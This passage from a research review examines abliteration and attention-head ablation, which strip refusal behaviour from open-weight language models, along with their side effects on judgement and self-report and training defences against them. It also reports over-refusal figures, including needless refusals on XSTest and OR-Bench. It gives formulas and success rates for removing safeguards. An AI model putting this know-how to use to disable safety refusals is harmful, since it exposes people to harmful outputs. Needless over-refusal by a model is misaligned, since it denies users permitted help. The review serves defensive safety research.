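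None of the studies above makes this comparison. The closest results are for Llama-3.1 8B. Yu and colleagues got harmful answers to 60 percent of requests with 91 heads turned off, and *Comparative Analysis* counted 24 refusals in 100 after Heretic's edit. But the two studies used different requests and counting methods, and *Comparative Analysis* gives no benchmark scores for that model. Young uses the same models and judge throughout, but compares only projection and ARA, and keeps first-token KL below a common limit instead of matching refusal. Because first-token KL does not track ability, edits that meet the same limit can reduce ability by very different amounts.

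David and Gervais test every method on the same models with the same tasks and scoring, so head ablation could be added to their design as another condition. That condition would need a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen heads, because removing random heads alone lowered general ability in the vision-language models.

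## Judgement and tone in published abliterated models

Benchmarks test whether a model still gets answers right, but they reveal little about its tendencies when no answer is clearly right, such as how optimistic it is or how readily it agrees. An edit could change these tendencies without changing any benchmark score, which would matter to anyone who lets an abliterated model make decisions.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that preliminary experiments suggested no change in the edited model's chat personality or in its behaviour outside refusal. Their evidence was a handful of printed replies from one model, Llama-3 8B. On harmless requests, the original and edited models wrote nearly the same text, often word for word. In one example, both described the same eyewear company, but the edited model ended with the company's valuation where the original gave its number of customers.

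In another, less reassuring example, the researchers listed five requests and asked the model which ones it would reject. The edited model picked the same three as the original, but its reasons made little sense. It said it would reject a request for weapon instructions because the question was factual rather than creative. The edit makes the model comply with most such requests, so its description of its own behaviour was probably wrong too.

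### 21,600 calls on share prices

Fafuła tested judgement on a much larger scale in July 2026, using part of a simulated investment fund in which AI agents write briefings on a company and debate its prospects. A model in the role of "Research Director" then predicts whether the share price will rise or fall. Fafuła changed only the model playing the director, and gave each one the same saved briefings and debates.

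The calls covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange on 18 Saturdays from March to July 2026. A model's answers vary at random, so each model made every call five times, for 5,400 calls per model (60 × 18 × 5). Fafuła used four models (Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and huihui-ai's abliterated version of each), for 21,600 calls in total.

Weekly price movements are close to random, so a more capable model has little advantage in predicting them. A consistent difference between two models is therefore more likely to reflect inclination than skill. The task also gave the models nothing to refuse, and the two original models completed all 10,800 of their calls without a refusal.

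Fafuła preregistered three predictions, putting them on record before collecting the data. Preregistration stops researchers from later presenting a striking result as the one they set out to test. The table shows how each abliterated model differed from its original, with 95 percent intervals in brackets for some of the differences.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward calls, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) | Preregistered |
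| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) | Exploratory |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 | Exploratory |
| Words of concession per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
| Length of self-criticism, words | +4.0 | +7.4 | Exploratory |
| Calls with a one-week horizon, percentage points | −0.2 | −42.0 | Exploratory |

Only the prediction of more upward calls had a clean test, and the result supported it. Fafuła had also predicted that abliterated models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower, but almost no calls from any of the four models had confidence that low. With a cut-off of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, Gemma's share of low-confidence calls rose from 16 to 30 percent, contrary to the prediction.

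The third prediction was about words of doubt in a "confession", a sentence in which the model had to argue against its own call. Fafuła had planned to fix the list of words before the run but did so only afterwards, and so treats the result as exploratory. Explicit words of uncertainty, such as "risk" and "doubt", became rarer in both models, but when words of concession such as "although" are also counted, the total falls in Qwen and rises in Gemma.

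The Warsaw market's rise of about 15 percent over the period cannot explain the extra optimism, because both versions of each model received the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen. Obvious damage from the edit is also an unlikely cause, since every answer came in the required format and Qwen followed the instructions equally well before and after the edit. Gemma's answers did become slightly vaguer about what would change its assessment.

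The extra upward calls did not make the models better at investing. The abliterated Gemma did better than the original when the market rose and worse when it fell, as expected of a model that predicts rises more often.

Gemma's results also show that stated confidence is a poor guide to behaviour. The model's stated confidence fell slightly after abliteration, but its five calls on the same share agreed about as often as before.

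### Two edits are a small sample

The 21,600 calls precisely measure how two edited models differ from their originals on one task, but two edits are a small sample for judging abliteration in general. Almost any fixed change to a model's weights could push its calls up or down. If each direction were equally likely, both models would become more optimistic one time in four. Fafuła calculated the intervals by resampling weeks, not edits, so they do not account for this. One model's confidence rose and the other's fell, which is consistent with arbitrary side effects.

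Fafuła does not report an equally large edit along an unrelated direction, which would help show whether the optimism comes from removing refusal. In the experiment on derailed replies, projecting out a random direction changed the wording of most replies. If random edits also raised upward calls by around ten points, the optimism would have little to do with refusal, although it would still affect anyone using these models.

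Fafuła argues that the edit must have disturbed an unrelated mechanism, because the task involved no refusals for it to remove. Although no model refused, the activations could still have had a component along r, as they normally do on harmless requests, and projection sets that component to zero. Perhaps a small amount of it makes a model more cautious without making it refuse. If the optimism disappeared under the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues, which keeps the usual amount, zeroing the component would be the likely cause.

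The study also used only one language (Polish), one role and one set of sampling settings, so the models might not be more optimistic under other conditions. Fafuła accepts that the shift could be a general increase in positivity or agreeableness.

Both edited models came from huihui-ai, which has not fully published its procedure, so the exact edit is unknown. Other edits of the same models might behave differently. Young found that the amount of refusal left can vary even between repeated runs of the same search. Side effects could vary too. Testing versions from a second publisher would show how much the results depend on the particular edit.

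### What else differs in a published model

Comparing an original model with a published abliterated version isolates the effect of the refusal edit only if the two models are otherwise identical. Fafuła came across two cases in which they were not.

In an earlier pilot, Fafuła compared two models, one of them abliterated, that different tools had quantised to 4 bits. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The abliterated model no longer gave low confidence scores, which suggested that abliteration removed doubt. This finding did not hold with uncompressed models, and Gemma gave low scores more often after abliteration. The number format may explain only part of the difference, because the pilot pair had other irregularities, including a patched chat template.

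The other case involved the chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the text a model receives. The abliterated Gemma came with an older template that wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and turned line breaks into visible codes. Fafuła found this by checking the prompts token by token, then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 calls again with the original template. Fafuła does not describe a specific false finding from the discarded run, but the garbled prompt could have caused any difference it showed.

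In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two published edited models with their originals, one block of weights at a time. In the edited version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, 100 of 843 blocks differed, and in the edited Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 144 did. All the changes were in the kinds of matrices that the publishers had named, and the chat templates were identical. But 89 of the changed Qwen blocks were also stored in a more precise number format than in the original, so the refusal edit is not the only difference between the two Qwen models.

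The two publishers also used different operations. The Qwen edit changes the matrices that write to the residual stream, as weight projection does. The Bolt edit changes matrices that read from it:

W' = W − λ(Wr)rᵀ

With λ = 1, this gives W'x = W(x − r(rᵀx)). The matrix's output is the same as if its input had no component along r, but the component is still in the stream, and any part of the model that the edit skips can still use it. The Bolt edit is also incomplete, because rounding to 4 bits left only about half of the intended removal in 28 of the matrices. A user therefore cannot tell from a label such as "abliterated" which edit a model has had or how fully it worked.

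Ko notes that fine-tuning limited to the same matrices would pass the same audit, so the audit cannot show how the matrices were changed. A stricter check is possible because, after a full projection, every column of W − W' should be a multiple of the same vector r in all the edited matrices, apart from rounding. Fafuła's models were uncompressed, which would make this easy to check, but neither study reports doing so. Some later variants, such as magnitude-preserving abliteration, would leave a different pattern.

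### Political statements and a readiness to agree

Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's legislature, wanted to know whether abliteration also removes political bias. The test used 19 pairs of opposing statements, 16 about Taiwan's status and three about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. One statement in each pair fitted the constitutional position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) or the documented record of 1989, and the other fitted Beijing's position. The models answered yes or no to each statement separately, and Ko calculated

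score = P(yes to Taiwan's side) − P(yes to Beijing's side)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The table gives the average scores before and after abliteration for statements in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

| Model | Yes to Taiwan's side | Yes to Beijing's side | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.12 | +0.05 |
| Qwen | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.33 | +0.30 |

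Bolt became more likely to agree with both sides of the dispute over Taiwan's status. Its probability of answering yes rose from 0.22 to 0.51 when it was asked directly whether Taiwan is a country, and from 0.42 to 0.60 for one wording of the question whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. These changes conflict as political opinions but are consistent with a greater tendency to say yes.

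The full test did not support the idea that abliteration had exposed a hidden leaning towards Beijing. A small pilot had suggested it, when Ko asked the second question once and the answer changed from no to yes. Script affected Bolt's answers far more than the edit did. On Taiwan's status, the original model scored 0.58 in Traditional Chinese and 0.05 when Ko converted the same statements to the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

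After abliteration, Qwen agreed much less with Beijing's side. It also stopped refusing to discuss 1989, having refused in 23 of 27 answers before the edit. Ko suggests that Qwen may have learned its refusals and some of its political messaging together, so that removing one weakened the other. But much of the messaging survived. In English and both Chinese scripts, the abliterated Qwen still answered yes at least 77 percent of the time when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

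Ko's evidence has some of the same gaps as Fafuła's. It covers only two edits and includes no random-direction control. The original Bolt also refused only once in 243 open answers, so the edit had almost no refusal to remove on these topics.

A tendency to agree might also explain some of the optimism in the share-price study, if answering "up" is like answering "yes" for a model. Asking half of the questions as "Will this share fall?" would separate optimism from agreement.

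### What edited models report about themselves

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, made their own edits and included the random-direction control that Fafuła's study lacks. They prefilled the start of each model's answer to a harmful request with compliant words, let the model continue, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They asked the same question about replies the models had written without a prefill. A model that can tell the two apart should label the prefilled replies as intended less often than the others.

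The gap between these two rates was largest in Qwen3-14B, at 74 percentage points. Projecting the refusal direction out of the weights brought it within 6 points of zero in all six edited models. In the four smaller models, projecting out a random direction also closed part of the gap, and in Qwen3-14B it worked about as well as projecting out the refusal direction. In Gemma-3-27B, random edits left an average gap of 17.6 points, close to the original, while the refusal edit left 2.4. A side effect that looks specific to removing refusal in one model may therefore result from almost any edit in another.

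The gap can shrink without the model losing self-knowledge. An abliterated model would probably have complied without the forced opening, so "yes, I meant to say that" may be closer to the truth than before the edit. In four of the six models, the gap shrank mainly because the model answered yes about more of the forced replies, which fits this explanation.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the refusal direction made Gemma3-27B report more about its internal state. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's residual stream and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Correct detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent after the edit, while false reports in trials with no added vector rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The researchers suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides an ability they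 already have.

A greater tendency to answer yes could produce the same figures. When a thought was present, the edit multiplied the odds of the model reporting it by about 15. The same increase in odds would raise a false-report rate of 0.5 percent to 7.3 percent, and a model with a rate of 0.5 percent can easily make no false reports in a limited number of trials. The edited model may therefore be no better than the original at detecting injected thoughts, and may instead report them on less evidence.

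### Personality and attention heads

A chat model's default personality also seems to correspond to a direction, described in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured the cosine between this direction and the refusal direction as −0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B. By the earlier formula, 1 − c², projecting out r would leave about 99 percent or more of a signal along the personality direction in both models. This supports the 2024 impression that the assistant's personality stays much the same.

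The calculation covers only the direct effect on one direction. Later layers could still respond differently, and optimism or agreeableness may lie along other directions that overlap more with r. Fafuła proposes measuring that overlap in each model, which might explain why confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma.

None of these studies switches off attention heads, so they give no direct evidence of how head ablation affects judgement or tone. The share-price test would work for head ablation with little change. Researchers could give the saved briefings to the original model, to a version with the heads switched off whose removal weakens refusal most, and to a version with the same number of random heads switched off. Because they can switch heads off while the original model runs, all three versions would use the same number format and chat template.

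## Training models so that refusal survives an edit

Weight projection works if refusal depends on one direction, and attention-head ablation works if it depends on a few heads. Training that spreads refusal more widely should therefore make an edit fail. Researchers have tried this by changing how a model learns to refuse, applying an edit, and counting the remaining refusals. They mostly wanted to protect open models, but their experiments also test the explanations of why the edits work.

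### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and nearly always begin the same way. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains the ethical reason. For a request to fake an email address for phishing, for example, the overview explains what email spoofing is. The researchers fine-tuned three models on these refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the models' abilities.

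They then abliterated each model, choosing the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70 percent of replies coherent. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, abliterated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
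| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Abliteration lowered refusal by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models but by less than 10 points in the retrained ones. However, the judge only sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and every safe reply counted as a refusal. A reply that gave only the neutral overview would count, and gibberish could too. The abliterated Llama-2 gave incoherent replies 11 percent of the time. The figures are therefore better evidence that the retrained models withheld harmful content than that they still refused.

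The study had no comparison model trained on short refusals to the same requests, so the extra refusal training might have helped regardless of length. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removing the refusal direction after ordinary refusal training still made Llama-3 8B answer 83.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 92.5 percent without the training. For Llama-2 7B, the figures were 73.3 and 90.4 percent. This suggests that more refusal training helps a little, but probably not enough to explain the results for longer refusals.

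It is less clear that longer refusals work by spreading the signal over more directions. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations at the end of the network, and found that abliteration reduced it less in the retrained models. But in Llama-2, the distance after abliteration was 83 in the ordinary model, which mostly stopped refusing, and 61 in the retrained one, which mostly kept refusing. A large distance is evidently not enough to preserve refusal.

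The training itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then lowered the scores of two retrained models further, by 4.6 points for Llama-2 and 5.2 for the smaller Qwen, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for their ordinary versions. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained models also declined harmless requests, which training on thousands of refusals could cause.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

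A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

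where p is the probability of removing the direction. The model can reduce the first term only by finding another way to refuse, and the last term discourages it from refusing everything. Since training changes the model's activations, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps.

The table shows the results, in percentages, before and after this training. XSTest consists mainly of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so lower compliance means more needless refusals.

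| Model | Harmful answers with the direction removed | MMLU | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3 → 10.4 | 65.9 → 65.2 | 97.2 → 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 → 21.1 | 58.9 → 58.2 | 92.4 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 → 18.8 | 52.0 → 52.4 | 89.2 → 88.7 |

These drawbacks are small, but the test may have been easier to pass than it looks. With the direction removed, the ordinary Llama-3 answered only 53.3 percent of harmful requests, while the same model answered about 92 percent in two later studies. Yu and colleagues used an affine version of the edit, which leaves in the amount of the direction that is typical of harmless requests, and they averaged the verdicts of three judge models. Either choice could have lowered the figure.

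Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, calculates the refusal direction once, before training, and removes it at random points in the network during training. It selects each layer with probability p and each token within that layer with probability p, so it edits the vector at a given layer and token with probability p². They also start some training replies with harmful text, so that the model learns to stop and refuse partway through. The table shows how p affected Llama-3 8B.

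| p | Share of vectors edited (p²) | Harmful answers with the direction removed | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection appeared abruptly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, probably because when training removes the direction from only a few vectors, the model can still use the remaining copies. Beyond 0.5, harmful answers hardly fell any further, but needless refusals rose from 28.5 to 49.5 percent on 200 harmless prompts chosen to provoke them.

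In the main results at p = 0.5, Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers 0.2 percent of the time and Gemma 7B 0.0 percent, but Llama-2 7B gave them 36.9 percent of the time. Llama-3's MMLU score barely changed, and its GSM8K score fell by 3 points. Its score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, a larger drop than ReFAT's 0.26.

Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, as ReFAT does. When they removed the direction from the retrained Llama-3, it still answered 75.8 percent of harmful requests. They found that a recalculated direction was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results. Several experiments support the general idea, but ReFAT's fall from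 53 to 10 percent needs replication.

### Removing every direction found so far

If a model learns to refuse without one direction, it may simply come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong therefore train in up to ten rounds. In each round they find the direction that now controls refusal, add it to a list, and train the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the list, the removal is

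x' = x − QQᵀx

With one direction, this is ordinary directional ablation. With ten, the model can't return to a direction from an earlier round.

In Llama-3 8B, training that removed only the latest direction each time produced several directions that could cause refusal, but removing all ten together raised harmful answers from 0 to 97 percent. When training removed the full list instead, the same test raised them to only 1 percent. However, this training already included almost exactly that removal, so removing a newly calculated direction is a harder test.

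The table shows results for two ways of calculating that direction. The trained direction comes from optimising for the strongest control over refusal. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, difference in means removed | Harmful answers, trained direction removed | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ordinary | 66.5 | 63.5 | 72 |
| Llama-2 7B, DeepRefusal | 1.0 | 2.5 | 60 |
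| Llama-2 7B, up to ten rounds | 1.5 | 0.0 | 46 |
| Llama-3 8B, ordinary | 92.0 | 93.0 | 98 |
| Llama-3 8B, DeepRefusal | 16.0 | 37.5 | 70 |
| Llama-3 8B, up to ten rounds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 92 |
| Gemma-2 9B, ordinary | 60.0 | 44.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2 9B, DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 6.5 | 62 |
| Gemma-2 9B, up to ten rounds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76 |

Both kinds of training protected all three models, but DeepRefusal reports that Llama-2 was well protected and Llama-3 less so, the reverse of what Xie and colleagues originally found. The two studies used different requests, and their training runs may have differed too.

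Training in rounds lowered Llama-3's accuracy on six general benchmarks only slightly, from 61.2 to 61.0 percent. Needless refusals rose by 6 points in Llama-3 but by 26 in Llama-2 and 24 in Gemma-2 9B, although these XSTest figures are based on only 50 prompts.

Needless refusals also complicate the evidence for protection. In this comparison, continuous adversarial training, an older defence that makes small changes to the input embeddings instead of removing a refusal direction, resisted ablation better than DeepRefusal. Averaged over four models and both directions, 5.5 percent of answers were harmful with the older defence and about 12 percent with DeepRefusal. But the Llama-3 model trained with the older defence complied with only 18 percent of the XSTest prompts. A model can resist an edit partly by refusing almost anything that sounds dangerous, so defences should be compared at similar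 rates of needless refusal.

Refusal surviving the edit doesn't prove that it now occupies more directions. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it in only a few dimensions. Coalson and Hong have better evidence of spreading, since adding any one of three of their ten directions made Llama-3 refuse over 90 percent of harmless requests. But the last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the later rounds may have produced a nonlinear form of refusal that no single direction captures.

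### Dropping attention heads at random

Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to attention heads. During training on harmful requests, they gave each head a 50 percent chance of being off and doubled the outputs of the rest to keep the average size the same. A head that normally adds 5 units along r would add either 0 or 10. In Llama-2 7B, about 512 of the 1,024 heads were off at each step, so the model couldn't rely on any small group of heads.

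The training used the models' own replies to 256 harmful instructions and, to preserve ability, their replies to harmless instructions with every head left on. The researchers applied the dropout to every layer, because choosing layers by where the important heads were might have tied the method to one model.

In the earlier head-removal experiments, the retrained models lost refusal much more slowly than the originals. Retraining reduced their abilities only slightly, with no score falling by more than 2.5 points across seven benchmarks and four models.

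Needless refusals hardly changed either. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, the refusal rate rose from 79.1 to 81.1 percent in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models, so a general increase in refusals does not explain the protection. But three of the four intact models already refused more than half of these prompts, a serious problem that the training left in place.

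The slower loss of refusal may mean that more heads now contribute to refusal, as Huang and colleagues conclude, or that refusal has moved partly away from r. In the second case, ranking heads by their output along r would select less important ones. Choosing heads by the effect of switching them off, as Zhou and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Wider searches and other attacks

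A defence that survives one edit may fail against a better version of that edit. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, two defences designed to stop people from fine-tuning a model for harmful uses. Neither was meant to stop abliteration. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the success rate in a Llama-3.1 8B model from 2 to 73 percent with SEAM, from 5 to 26 percent with TAR, and from 13 to 85 percent with no defence.

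These rates count a request as answered if any of many edited versions answered it, so they show what an attacker can achieve with many attempts, not how often one edited model answers. With SEAM, a version chosen at random succeeded on 4 percent of requests, while the best version on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58 percent. With TAR, the figures were 5 and 6 percent. Testing one randomly chosen edit could therefore make SEAM look almost perfect, while TAR's weakness appeared mainly when the attacker could combine many attempts.

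Kuo and colleagues also added abliteration to the training of these defences, which reduced attack success by 10 to 20 percent. This gain is modest compared with those of ReFAT and DeepRefusal, though the attacks and base defences differ.

Protection against projection also may not extend to attacks that don't change the weights. Coalson and Hong trained a Llama-3 model in rounds, and it gave no harmful answers after the difference-in-means direction was removed. However, an attack that controls the start of the reply still succeeded at least 83 percent of the time.

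Young points out that a defence built around direction estimation may lose its value against methods such as ARA, which do not estimate a refusal direction. None of the papers behind the defences above tests ARA.

### Whether protection carries over between the edits

Spreading refusal over more heads is different from spreading it over more directions. Suppose r and a second direction s, at right angles to it, can both cause refusal, and a model starts with 10 units of refusal signal in total. The table shows how much of that signal remains after each edit, assuming nothing else in the model responds to the edit.

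| How the model writes refusal | After projecting out r | After switching off head A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A writes 10 units along r | 0 | 0 |
| Ten heads, including A, each write 1 unit along r | 0 | 9 |
| Head A writes 5 units along r and 5 along s | 5 | 0 |
| Ten heads, including A, each write 0.5 units along r and 0.5 along s | 5 | 9 |

Only the last arrangement resists both edits.

Head dropout could easily produce the second arrangement. The late MLPs that help turn the signal into a refusal may already respond to r, so the simplest change would be for the other heads to write along r too. Training with r removed could produce the third arrangement, because the heads that already carry information about harm could learn to write it in a new direction. These are guesses, since training could change both the heads and the directions.

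The papers on these defences do not test whether protection against one edit carries over to the other. Huang and colleagues switch off heads in their retrained models but do not project out the refusal direction. The studies of longer refusals and of training with the direction removed project out the direction but do not switch off heads. Llama-3 8B would be a good model for this test, because researchers have already trained versions of it with head dropout, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and repeated rounds of removal. Applying both edits to each version, and to one trained on the same refusals without a defence, would show which of the four arrangements each method comes closest to.
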